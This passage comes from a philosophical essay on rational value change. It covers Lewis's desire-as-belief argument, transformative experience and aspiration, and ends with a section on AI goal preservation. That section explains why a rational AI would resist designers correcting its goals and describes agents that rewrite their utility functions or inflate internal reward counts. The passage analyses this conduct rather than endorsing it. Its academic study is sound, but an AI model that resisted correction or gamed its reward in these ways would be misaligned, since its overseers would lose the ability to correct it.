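and it has to remain true as she learns more. Lewis gave a simpler proof against it in 1996. Suppose a woman is waiting to hear whether the council has approved a footbridge, so that A is "the council approved the bridge" and G is "approving it is good".

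1. V(A) is an average over the ways in which A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. Learning that A is true doesn't change those weights, so it shouldn't change V(A).
2. If the equation holds both before and after she learns A, then learning A can't change P(G) either. So P(G) must equal the probability of G given A.
3. She may learn other things first, and this equality must hold after them too. But some news makes it false.

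To see why, suppose A and G are at first independent and each has probability 1/2, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Then a well-informed friend tells her, "If they turned it down, they turned down a good bridge." This rules out only the case in which the council rejected a bad bridge, so she learns that at least one of A and G is true.

| Case | Before the remark | After the remark |
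|---|---|---|
| Approved and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Approved and bad | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Rejected and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Rejected and bad | 1/4 | 0 |

The bridge is good in two of the three remaining cases, so P(G) is now 2/3. The council approved it in two of the three, and it is good in only one of those, so P(G | A) is still 1/2 and the required equality fails. The friend's remark raised P(G) only by eliminating a case in which the council rejected the bridge.

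### The replies

*Defending desire-as-belief* (Price, 1989) replaced the equation with a conditional one, on which V(A) equals the probability of G given A. The woman's desire for the bridge is then 1/2 before the friend's remark, after it, and when she learns that the council approved. This is a sensible measure of how much she should want the bridge, since a bridge that never gets built does her no good.

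The conditional version implies that every rational person must score complete worlds in the same way. A complete world is a possible world described so fully that it settles every question, including what is good. Given that such a world is the actual one, the probability that it is good must be 1 or 0, whatever the woman believes. People can therefore differ only about which world they are in. The result is a fixed-value model in which the standard of goodness serves as everyone's utility function.

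*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) uses an example to show that goodness also has to come in degrees. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain, say with probability 0.95, that saving Ann would be good, and you think the same about Bob. You want to save both about twice as much as you want to save either one. The original equation would then require you to believe with probability 1.9 that saving both is good, but no probability can exceed 1. *Desire, belief and expectation* (Broome 1991) had already proposed that rational desire matches expected goodness, the sum of each degree of goodness multiplied by its probability. Broome argued that this thesis is consistent with decision theory and that both Lewis and his opponents should accept it. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* later proved that Broome's thesis can't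 hold together with three other reasonable conditions except in trivial cases.

In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) strengthened Lewis's result and then suggested three ways to escape it. The result might apply only to extremely idealised agents, or decision theory might be unable to express what Lewis's opponents believe. The third way is to measure desirability with causal decision theory, which evaluates an event by what it would bring about, not by what it indicates. Jeffrey's average measures how good the bridge is likely to be if the council has in fact approved it, whereas the causal version measures how good it would be if the council were to approve it. After the friend's remark, there is a 1/3 chance that the council approved a good bridge and a 1/3 chance that it rejected a good one, which would still have been good if approved. The causal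 version therefore gives 2/3, the same as P(G). When the woman learns that the council approved the bridge, both numbers fall to 1/2, so the equation still holds.

That calculation changes each possible situation just enough for the council to have approved the bridge. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, agrees that Lewis's argument can't be stated for this version of causal decision theory. But he objects to the version on other grounds, and he rebuilds the argument for some of its rivals. He would rather question whether every proposition is one that a person can learn. In particular, he doubts that we can learn purely factual information without changing any of our views about what is good.

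In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) avoid the contradiction by dividing each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part and assuming that the two are probabilistically independent. Learning a fact then never changes P(G), so the equation still holds. The friend's remark causes trouble because it mixes fact and value. After hearing it, the woman should become less confident that the bridge is good if she learns that the council approved it, and it would be strange to insist that her desire for it stay the same. Bradley and List conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

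Their assumption suits an agent who knows the council's decision tells her nothing about the bridge's merits, but not one who thinks the council usually chooses well, since for her the approval is evidence that the bridge is good. Bradley and List accept that she could keep the equation and give up the first step of Lewis's proof. Bradley and Stefánsson think everyone who uses Jeffrey's theory in the standard way should give up that step. If desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, it falls to zero once the news is certain. A healthy man isn't excited to hear that he will survive the day, though he would be devastated to hear that he won't. They add that this doesn't mean he has changed his mind about which worlds are better.

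Hájek and Pettit suggest another way to avoid Lewis's conclusion. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", then the proposition G changes whenever the speaker's state of mind changes, and Lewis's proof requires it to stay the same. But then a woman who calls the bridge good and a man who calls it bad would each be reporting their own attitude, so they wouldn't contradict each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people assume their minds work alike, so a difference in approval suggests that one of the two has made a mistake and gives them something to discuss.

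Philosophers still disagree about whether desires are beliefs. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, claims that Lewis's argument relies on an assumption that can be proved false from Lewis's own principles. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, examines Alex Gregory's view that a desire is a belief about normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of doing something. A smoker who wants to quit is a difficult case for this view, because she may want a cigarette while sincerely denying that she has any good reason to smoke it.

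### Does the proof reach Ammann's claim?

Lewis refuted an equation between how much someone wants one proposition and how strongly she believes another. Ammann doesn't propose such an equation, or say that wanting the bridge consists in giving some probability to the sentence "the bridge is good". Lewis's argument can seem to apply because Ammann's single structure sounds like a state that is at once a belief and a desire, and Hájek and Pettit quote a remark in which Lewis treats talk of such states as another way of describing his target. But the bacterium's chemistry both tracks sugar and drives the bacterium forward, and the bacterium has no beliefs about goodness. As Williams observes, decision theory describes the roles of belief and desire without settling what fills them.

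Lewis's proof also assumes, in its first step, that the agent's scores for complete worlds stay constant while she learns. Williams makes this assumption explicit, and Ammann rejects it. If every change of belief is also a change of value, learning that the council approved the bridge could alter those scores, and V(A) with them. So one can't use the proof against Ammann without first assuming the fixed-value model.

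Ammann's claim escapes this refutation partly because it is so loose. Lewis's opponent committed himself to an exact equality, which a four-row table was enough to refute. Ammann allows for changes of value too small to affect behaviour, so if a woman learned the boiling point of tungsten and chose exactly as before, that wouldn't count against the claim. Testing it would require specifying which beliefs and values should change together, and by how much. The results from rats with little training suggest that some beliefs and values can change separately.

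### Stating, copying and preserving a value

Benson-Tilsen accepts that a person can state some of her values. She could write down that a certain man is a good friend and leave the note somewhere she will trust it. He thinks the note alone could express the value, and could even specify it more exactly than her untidy habits of caring about him do. But the note works only for a reader who can find the man, knows what friends do for each other and wants to be his friend. If she loses her memory, she can read the note and visit him out of duty, but she will have to become his friend again.

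Copying a value to someone else raises a further problem, as the picnic shows. The first woman's ranking of news about the weather fits either pair of columns in the table, so an observer who knows only the ranking can't tell which set of desirabilities to copy unless he also learns what she believes. Suppose he copies one set into a man who thinks sun, cloud and rain equally likely. With desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1, the man is indifferent between hearing that it will be cloudy and hearing that it won't. With 2/3, 0 and −2, he would rather hear that it will be cloudy, because that news scores 0 and the news that it won't be cloudy scores −2/3.

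Knowing the right number for blueberries would be no use to someone who couldn't recognize them. After its ontological crisis, de Blanc's machine would likewise be unable to identify what its goal referred to, even if it had preserved every symbol of that goal.

If Benson-Tilsen is right about friendship, some values are hard to destroy but also hard to keep unchanged. A woman who forgets her friend's birthday may remember him when she passes his street, and one who moves away may think of him when she hears a joke he would like. Each of these reminders can restore the others, but all of them change as she meets new people and learns new things about him. Unlike the note, which she can keep unchanged for forty years by never opening it, the friendship lasts only if she sees him, which will keep changing what she values in him.

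## Choosing to become someone with different values

Seeing an old friend changes a person's values slowly, without anyone having to plan for it. Having a child, emigrating or joining the army can change them far more, and people usually know this before they choose. It is hard to see how a person can choose by expected utility if the choice may replace the values she used to evaluate the outcomes.

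### A room without colour

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) that the usual way of deciding whether to have a child is not rational. A woman imagines what having a child would be like, compares this with staying childless, and picks whichever seems better. To do this rationally, she needs at least a rough utility for each outcome. When she decides this way, the utility of having a child depends mostly on what it would be like for her, and Paul thinks she can't find that out without having one.

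Paul supports this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When she first sees something red, she still learns what red looks like. Paul argues that before then, Mary couldn't know whether the sight would delight or terrify her, so she had no basis for assigning it a utility, though she might have guessed correctly.

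Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. She thinks having a first child is such an experience. If she is right, what a childless woman imagines about parenthood gives her no rational basis for either having a child or staying childless.

An experience is personally transformative if it greatly changes what it is like to be someone, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. For most people, having a first child does this and also teaches them what a new kind of experience is like, but an experience can have one effect without the other. Tasting Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, teaches a visitor something new without changing what she cares about. The woman who spent a year in an office with a coffee machine already knew what coffee tasted like, but her preference between drinks changed. The visitor has the same utility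 function throughout, but before the tasting she doesn't know what score it gives Vegemite. The office worker's score for coffee changed over the year, and it could have changed even if she had known all the scores in advance.

### Asking other parents

Paul denies that other parents can tell the woman what she needs to know. Paul borrows the Vegemite example from David Lewis, who had never tasted it and said that no lessons about it would teach him what it was like. Hearing that it resembles Marmite helps only people who have eaten Marmite. In Paul's view, looking after a nephew is also too different from raising one's own child. Paul also thinks the woman can't rely on rules for choosing under ignorance. The maximin rule, for example, picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The woman wouldn't need probabilities to apply it, but she would still need to know how bad each outcome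 is.

One can reply that she needs to know only how good parenthood would be for her, not what it would be like. Suppose she scores a childless life at 5. From what people like her report, she estimates a 60% chance that parenthood would be worth 8 to her and a 40% chance that it would be worth 1. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2, which is more than 5, so she should have a child. She can calculate this without knowing how it feels to hold her own baby. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, calls this the fine-graining response, since it splits "have a child" into several outcomes with different utilities.

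Paul considers splitting the Vegemite case into "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting", and objects that someone who has never tasted it can't tell how intense either would be. This is a good objection to vague labels, but the woman's outcomes already include numbers, though it is fair to ask where she got them. Paul concedes that if a perfect physical duplicate of the woman had a child and told her what utilities to assign, the woman could use decision theory. Paul also thinks the duplicate probably couldn't teach her what the experience is like. Paul therefore accepts that a person can know how good an experience will be without knowing what it is like. The remaining dispute is about how closely other parents resemble the woman, which is a matter of degree.

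The available evidence is poor. Paul cites research in which parents with children at home report lower average satisfaction with life than other people, and a study in which fathers reported higher satisfaction and mothers did not. Nobody has established which traits make someone likely to do well as a parent. Parents and childless people also differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how any one parent would have fared without children. But poor evidence is a reason to be less confident in one's estimates, and Paul allows rough estimates in other decisions.

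According to the John Templeton Foundation, Paul and a colleague, Xie, set out to survey expectant parents before and after the birth to see whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that only the experience could teach them. If they do, this will support Paul's claim about knowing what parenthood is like. To test whether people can assign utilities in advance, a study would also have to record how much they expected to value being parents, compare that with what they later reported, and check whether talking to other parents had made their forecasts more accurate.

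Paul also objects to deciding by statistics at all. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but decides against having one because childless people do better on average. Paul finds this bizarre because Sally's feelings play no part in the decision. But Sally can treat her feelings as evidence. If people who have always wanted children enjoy them more than others do, she should expect to do better than the average parent. She would still be thinking about herself the way a doctor might think about a patient, and Paul is right that people don't ordinarily decide to have children that way. That doesn't show they would be wrong to do so, and many people decide about surgery this way.

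### Choosing in order to find out

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul proposes that the woman instead ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. She already values discovery to some degree, so she can give it a utility even if she has no idea whether she will enjoy what she discovers. Someone who would rather keep the life she knows can rationally decline.

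This is a sensible way to decide whether to try Vegemite, where the worst result is an unpleasant mouthful. With a child, the woman has to weigh the benefit of finding out against everything else about the experience, and Paul warns that what it is like to have a child might be so good or so bad that no other consideration matters. The woman can't judge whether the discovery is worthwhile without some idea of how bad the experience could be. Hardly anyone would give up a leg to find out what that is like. So the proposal seems to need the rough utilities that Paul says are unavailable. If the woman can get them from other people, she can include her curiosity among the things she cares about, but she no longer has to decide on that basis alone.

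The proposal also doesn't help with the change in her values, because the parent she becomes may not share her current wish to find out.

### Two sets of scores

Pettigrew had been trying for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He disliked the thought of having less time for his friends, but he had watched other people become parents and come to prefer time with their children, without liking their friends any less. Even if he had been certain this would happen to him, he would still have had to decide whether to use the scores he gave at the time or the ones he would give as a parent.

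He proposes that a person should choose as if on behalf of a group, made up of her past, present and future selves. Each self gives the outcome a utility, each has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The utility to use in the decision is the weighted average:

U(outcome) = w₁U₁(outcome) + w₂U₂(outcome) + … + wₙUₙ(outcome)

Suppose a young man can become a trader (option A) or a nurse (option B). He loves excitement, so he now scores trading at 6 and nursing at 3. He expects that after some years as a trader he would be tired of it and score it at 2. If he became a nurse, he would come to care about his patients and score nursing at 7. Ignoring his past selves, the two options compare as follows:

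| Option | Score now | Score later | Equal weights | Weights of 0.8 now and 0.2 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trader | 6 | 2 | 4 | 5.2 |
| B: nurse | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3.8 |

With equal weights he should become a nurse, but if his present self gets a weight of 0.8 he should become a trader. The two options tie when that weight is 0.625.

The young man may also be unsure how his values will change. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) gives the example of war, which may leave one person kinder, another more callous and a third hardly changed. If he thinks nursing might leave his values as they are, so that he would still score it at 3, then with equal weights he should choose it only if the chance that his values will change is above one half. Pettigrew averages the selves' utilities but not their probabilities. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, so the present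 self can use the best evidence it has, including evidence about what the others believe, but they share no such aim for their values.

### What could justify the weights

Pettigrew's blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) bases the weights on something like moral duty. The present self decides for the whole group of selves, much as an office-holder does until a successor takes over. It owes later selves some weight because they will live with the results, and it may owe past selves some if it benefits from their sacrifices. Pettigrew allows it to favour its own values somewhat, and accepts that these duties don't determine how much weight each self should get. If both sets of weights in the table are permissible, the young man may choose either job.

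It is also puzzling what he could owe the nurse. If he becomes a trader, the nurse who would have scored nursing at 7 will never exist, and so cannot complain. The weary trader will exist, but he might dislike nursing even more than trading. A duty to those who live with a choice explains why the trader's 2 should count against trading, but it is less clear that it explains why the nurse's 7 should count in favour of nursing.

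The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a different basis for weighting selves. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he argued that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological connections, and that identity matters less morally when these connections are weaker. One could therefore give less weight to later selves with whom one has less in common. But then the more an option changes a person, the less weight the resulting self gets. Suppose nursing would change the young man so much that his later self gets a weight of only 0.2, while the trader, who would be more like him, gets 0.5. Nursing then scores 3.8 and trading 4, so he should become a trader. These weights favour staying the same, and someone who hopes to change would have no reason to accept them.

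A weighted average that ignores how the later self came about can favor joining a cult. Suppose the young man now scores the cult at 0, but its members become so devoted that he would later score it at 30. Even with a weight of only 0.2 on the later self, joining scores 6, more than either job. One could refuse to count values that arose through manipulation, but that requires a standard for judging changes of value, which a weighted average doesn't supply. One could also ask what the 30 means, and whether it is on the same scale as the young man's 6.

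### Putting two selves on one scale

Because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary, we could halve the later scores in the table without misdescribing either later self's preferences. But with equal weights, trading would then score 3.5 and nursing 3.25, so the young man should become a trader. The choice of zero point also matters, because the later trader and the later nurse have different utility functions. If we instead add 3 to all the later trader's original utilities, trading rises to 5.5 and again beats nursing.

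Pettigrew considers several ways to put the utilities of different selves on one scale. The simplest gives each self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. He objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible possibilities. Each one becomes his new worst outcome and scores 0, which raises the scores of the outcomes between it and the best. Michael's utility for a lemon ice cream therefore rises, although he likes it no more than before.

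The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by imagining oneself in their place with their preferences. A man could compare his present and future selves the same way, by asking whether he would rather be his present self losing a job or his future self watching his child lose one. But if Paul is right about transformative experience, he can't accurately imagine being that future self.

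It would also be enough to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves, as long as neither self is indifferent between them. Pettigrew adapts this idea from Jacob Ross's work on uncertainty between moral theories. Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who is choosing between police work and conservation work. She now values self-direction fairly highly, but police work would lead her to value conformity more. She might expect both selves to agree about how much better chocolate ice cream is than vanilla, but that would fix only the unit of the scale. They could still disagree about the value of every complete outcome, because a complete outcome also specifies her job, and after the change she would value every outcome that includes police work more than she does now.

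Pettigrew puts a person's present and later scores on the same scale by comparing the change in her score for one outcome with the difference between her present scores for two outcomes. Suppose Aneri now scores police work with vanilla ice cream at 3 and police work with chocolate at 4. If joining the police would raise her score for police work with chocolate by the same amount as that difference, her later score for it would be 5. Two comparisons of this kind fix both the zero and the unit of her later scale.

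This assumes that utilities measure real strengths of desire, as Pettigrew believes, and aren't just summaries of choices. A serving officer who remembers her old values might be able to make such comparisons. But Aneri needs them before she chooses, when she isn't yet an officer, so she has to rely on what serving officers say about how their own values changed. Pettigrew's method therefore needs testimony as much as the fine-graining response does.

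The rule is also hard for a bounded agent to follow. Pettigrew accepts that it can recommend different options depending on how finely a person divides up the outcomes. His remedy is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. But some of those selves will care about things the present self has no concept of, so Aneri can't list them, just as Columbus couldn't list a new continent.

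### Working towards a value one doesn't yet have

Paul and Pettigrew ask how to choose given that one will acquire new values, but they don't try to explain where those values come from. The 7 in the table would have the same effect whether the nurse learned to care about patients over ten years or woke up caring about them after a blow to the head. Agnes Callard's account of aspiration covers the gradual case. An aspirant works to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. On this view, there may be no single moment when the woman chooses to become a parent. As Thomason's review of *Aspiration* explains, people who decide to have children imagine parenthood, read about it and watch other people's children, and the decision is one step in this longer process.

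In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) sets out a dilemma that seems to make it impossible to choose to become someone with different values. She adapts it from Galen Strawson, who argued that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do. When someone comes to have a new value, either it follows from values she already had or it doesn't.

If the new value follows from her old ones, she has only worked out what they implied. Callard uses the philosopher Jean Hampton's story of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since his teens and finally left Wall Street for clown school. He needed courage, but he didn't have to learn what he wanted. Even if he had acquired the wish to be a clown through his own earlier efforts, the same dilemma would apply to them, and if we kept going back, we would eventually reach a child too young to have made any.

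If an agent's new value doesn't follow from her old ones, nothing she cared about gave her a reason to acquire it. She may have acquired it by luck or through someone else's influence, but she didn't bring the change about rationally.

Callard thinks both halves of the dilemma assume that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. In her account, the aspirant instead treats the person she hopes to become as the authority, and regards herself as an imperfect version of that person. This connects the two selves, so the change isn't random, but the value is still new because it doesn't derive from her old ones. The aspirant's present desires can cause everything she does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. But the standard for judging those desires comes from the appreciation of the new value that she is working towards.

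Agnes Callard calls the reasons for working to acquire new values "proleptic", or anticipatory. One side of a proleptic reason appeals to the aspirant as she is now, and she can fully see the other side only once she has become the person with those values.

### Learning to love music

Callard's main example is a woman who wants to appreciate classical music. She takes a class and tries to please her teacher. At concerts she pinches herself to stay awake, and she promises herself chocolate if she gets to the end of an opera. The chocolate and the teacher's approval appeal to her now, but they aren't all she wants. As an aspirant, she would be disappointed to end up with a good mark and a box of chocolates if music still bored her.

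A defender of fixed values will say that the student already wanted to become a music lover, and that the class was a means to this, as the yellow box was a means to chocolate. On this view she only had to fill in the details of her goal, like a man who wants an entertaining evening and hasn't chosen between a party and a film. Callard answers that the man can act on the part of his goal he already understands, for example by finishing his work in the afternoon, whereas the student can't separate what she understands about music from what she doesn't.

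That seems too strong, because "I want to hear what my teacher hears" is clear enough to get the student to class. Callard is more convincing when she says that aspirants can't assess their own progress. If the man is bored at the party, he knows that the evening has failed, but if the student is bored by a quartet that her teacher admires, she suspects that she is listening badly. Unlike Stigler and Becker's listener or the banker who became a clown, she has to rely on a standard that she can't yet apply herself.

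It is harder to believe that her future self supplies this standard. She might come to love Wagner, or find him overblown and love Bach, or discover through the class that she prefers dancing. Each of these later selves could say, in Callard's words, "This was what I was after all along". If she gives up after a year, there will be no music-loving self, yet it still made sense to say in the first term that she was listening badly. The teacher's standard was there throughout. Callard gives teachers a large role, but insists that the student can't leave the understanding to them the way a patient leaves medicine to a doctor. That is true, but it shows only that the student has to make the standard her own, not that her future self supplied it.

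Callard considers whether the music itself could guide the student, without any appeal to a later self. She replies that pinching oneself awake is hardly a response to the beauty of a symphony, and counts as one only because it is a step towards listening without needing to pinch. Her point is sound, but it would be enough for the student to have a rough idea of what better listening is and to aim for it.

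In *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, Wolfson (2024) objects that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no actual desire for them. Most people who take up music already like some of it. A student who enjoyed a tune on the radio has an ordinary reason to hear more, and doesn't need to pinch herself to keep listening.

Wolfson's complaint suggests a simpler way out of the dilemma. An old value can give someone a reason to explore without determining what she will find. Liking one tune is a reason to go to a concert, but it doesn't imply a love of late Beethoven, just as a child's hatred of violence doesn't imply pacifism. At the concert she may like something else, which gives her a reason for the next step. Each step makes sense given what she values at the time, but the value she ends up with didn't follow from the values she started with.

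Callard would object that whatever the old values left open must then be a matter of luck. Some of it is luck, since the student didn't choose which tune was on the radio, and Callard accepts that an accidental encounter often starts the process. She denies that such accidents can explain years of practice, and surely she is right. But a series of small reasons might explain the practice, and the student could have fully understood each one at the time. This explanation works less well for someone who perseveres through months of boredom before liking anything, which is the case where Callard's account was most needed.

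Of the three accounts, only Callard's is about how a new value arises, and it covers only part of the process. It explains how a person can rationally try to acquire a value she doesn't yet have, but not why those efforts succeed for one student, who comes to hear what the teacher hears, and fail for another who is equally diligent. Callard leaves room for an ordinary causal explanation, which might include growing skill, the reward of finally following a fugue, or the student's view of herself as a concertgoer. Unlike the smoker who wants to quit, the student is sorry when she lapses from her new habit. If her mind wanders during the slow movement, she counts it as a failure, even though she doesn't yet love the music.

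## Whether a rational agent would let its values change

The music student goes to classes because she wants her values to change. A well-known argument from AI research implies that most rational agents would instead protect the values they already have. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to preserve their goals unless their designers counteract this tendency. If he is right, the changes that developmental accounts describe happen mainly to agents that can't foresee or prevent them.

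### Why an agent would protect its values

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, gives the core of the reasoning, which has four steps:

1. An agent chooses whatever it expects to do best by the values it has when it chooses.
2. It can foresee that its later self will act on whatever values it has by then.
3. A later self with different values will do less for the present values than a later self that still shares them.
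4. So the agent expects to do better by keeping its values, and it will resist changes to them.

Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it destroys what it used to care about. A less drastic change gives the same result. Suppose a librarian could take a pill that would make her a devoted gardener. By her present values, a life in the library scores 10 and a life of gardening scores 4, because she would let the library run down. As a gardener, she would score her new life at 12. But the librarian is the one choosing, so she compares 10 with 4 and refuses the pill. She may know that the gardener's score would be 12, but she treats it only as a fact about how the gardener would feel. Under Pettigrew's averaging rule, and assuming both selves' scores are on the same scale, she would take the pill only if the gardener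 had more than three quarters of the weight.

The argument concerns only terminal values. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the tendency to preserve them goal-content integrity. Bostrom notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental values as it learns. He also thinks that preserving goals is in a sense more basic than self-preservation, because a program that can copy itself has no special reason to keep any particular copy running as long as some copy still pursues the goal.

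The argument also assumes that the agent has definite values to protect. Omohundro supports this by arguing that inconsistent agents, such as those with circular preferences, are at a disadvantage. Competition removes only the weaknesses that rivals already exploit, but a machine that examined its own design could look for every weakness and remove it in advance. It would then state its goals explicitly so that later versions of itself could preserve them.

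This gives an agent a reason to make its preferences consistent, but consistency doesn't determine which preferences it ends up with. The child who hates violence could reach consistency as either a pacifist or a supporter of a strong state. Until she has settled the question, the advice to protect her values doesn't help her decide which to become.

### Judging the future by present or future values

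The librarian refuses the pill because she judges the gardener's life by a librarian's values. If she judged each future by the values she would have in it, she would compare 10 with 12 and take the pill. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses how this difference affects whether a rational agent would change its values.

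In their model, the agent makes two choices at every step. It chooses what to do in the world, and it chooses the utility function it will use from the next step on. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, and each later step counts for less than the one before by a factor γ. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
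- An ignorant agent scores every future step by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now whatever changes it makes to itself.
- A realistic agent also scores every future step by its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions.

Their example is a machine that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To use invented numbers, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that, by the original function, the machine averages 0.6 a step while it is trying to win and would average 0.1 if it stopped trying.

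| Agent | Expected total if it keeps its function | Expected total if it replaces it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of the result in each row. For a hedonistic agent, the best policy is to switch to a utility function that is always satisfied. An ignorant agent is indifferent between changing itself and staying the same, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally makes only changes that are harmless by its original utility function, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent already knows what each change would do to it, and they leave open what happens when it has to learn this.

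The hedonistic agent and the realistic agent both maximise an expected total, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't favour either. Goal preservation follows only for an agent that foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present values. People seem to be a mixture of the two. A man might be glad to lose an ambition that makes him miserable, yet refuse a drug that would make him happy to neglect his children. One could reply that contentment was among his present values all along, which would make him a realistic agent, but this has the usual weakness of appeals to a deeper value.

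Even an agent that keeps its utility function may not do what its designers hoped. Omohundro points out that a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of victories could raise the count without winning. If its designers gave it the wrong goal, a realistic agent will also resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to develop with experience, it will want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns, just as a realistic child who could fix her values at six would still pursue a six-year-old's interests as an adult.

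### When an agent has reason to change

Realistic agents will still change their values in some situations, because a later self with different values sometimes serves their present values better. In *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, Bagiński gives the example of a compromise between two agents whose preferences conflict. Suppose the librarian and a neighbour both claim a plot of land. She scores a library there at 10 and a garden at 0, and he scores them the other way round. If they fight over it, each has an even chance of getting the whole plot, but fighting lowers each one's score by 3, so each expects 5 − 3 = 2. By their present values, each would score a reading room with a garden around it at 6. If both come to want that, they have no reason to fight, and each gets 4 more than they would expect from fighting.

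They could also agree to build the reading room without changing what they want, but then each would have a motive to break the agreement later. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a terminal value and let others verify that it has. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a related case, in which an agent comes to value retaliation for its own sake, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and reveals this to deter attacks. In both cases, other agents have to be able to inspect the agent's values. Programs might be able to allow this, but people have to rely on promises and reputations, which they can fake.

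An agent may also accept a change because the alternative is worse. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a page from Omohundro's company, describes a chess robot that resists being changed to value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. But a system that has lost a war would rather accept new goals that keep part of the old ones than be destroyed, and a very poor one might take payment to promote a marketer's products. Likewise, if the librarian's only alternative to the pill were death, which she scores at 0, she would choose the pill, which she scores at 4.

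Omohundro and Bostrom both note that an agent might also delete a part of its utility function that took a lot of memory to store and would probably never apply. As in the other cases, it would judge the change by its present values. So these cases are exceptions to the conclusion that agents resist change, but they rely on the same reasoning.

Meta-values create a much larger exception. Omohundro mentions an agent whose only goal is for the utility function stored inside it to equal zero for as long as possible. He calls this obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system, but plenty of people want to have different values. Bostrom mentions the goal of becoming someone motivated by compassion. He also notes that people who decide to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even though they don't particularly value it yet or even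 like children. Perhaps they want to become people who care about someone in that way, or they want the experience and social role of a parent, which they can't have unless their values change.

The music student has a meta-value of this kind, so the goal-preservation argument gives her no reason to skip her class. The more an agent wants its values to develop, the less we can infer from the argument about whether they will stay the same. The argument is most informative about agents like the chess robot, whose one goal concerns only the outside world.

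Bagiński's other exception is an ontological crisis, which forces an agent to reinterpret its values even if it wants to preserve them.

### Can an agent keep its values if it wants to?

Ammann thinks that an agent seldom gets to decide whether to fix its values or let them change. She writes in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* that "as a real agent, you simply don't get the choice".

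People have some influence over whether their values change. A monk may enter a monastery partly to protect his faith, and a gambler who has quit may stay away from casinos. Neither can be sure of success, but both affect how likely their values are to change. The goal-preservation argument implies that agents will make such efforts, and it could be correct even if the efforts often failed.

A very capable AI system might have far more control. It could store a copy of its utility function and regularly check the one it was using against the copy. Ammann grants that such systems might come close enough to the ideal agent of decision theory to have a real choice, and that rationality would then favour fixed values. She still thinks it most likely that even highly advanced systems will remain so involved with their surroundings that their values keep changing significantly.

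She offers this as a guess, but her view of beliefs and values gives a reason for it. If every change of belief is also a change of value, an agent can freeze its values completely only if it stops learning, which is usually a poor way to pursue them. Suppose an agent expects to score 10, judged by its present values, if it stops learning now. If it continued, what it learned would raise the score to 14, but the accompanying drift in its values would lower it to 13. The agent should therefore keep learning and accept the drift. Omohundro's own reasoning leads to this result, so a rational agent that could fix its values might still choose not to fix them completely.

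Greater capability could make values either more or less stable. A more capable system could guard its values better, but it would also make more discoveries that didn't fit its old concepts. It might eventually reach a theory of the world that it never had to revise, and would then have less need to guard its values against new discoveries. Neither Ammann nor Omohundro has evidence about which effect would be largest.

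### The benefit of making values more precise

Bostrom suggests that people are often happy to let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, such people should expect to benefit from finding out before they act.

London and Mohseni model value refinement as splitting one coarse option, A, into two finer ones. For example, Clara values honesty, and a friend who has written a bad novel wants her opinion. She scores telling him the truth at 6 and avoiding the subject at 5, but she hasn't yet distinguished between different ways of telling him the truth. On reflection, she might separate talking the book through with him from sending him a list of its faults.

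They assume that the agent's present score for the coarse option anticipates what she will think after reflection:

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

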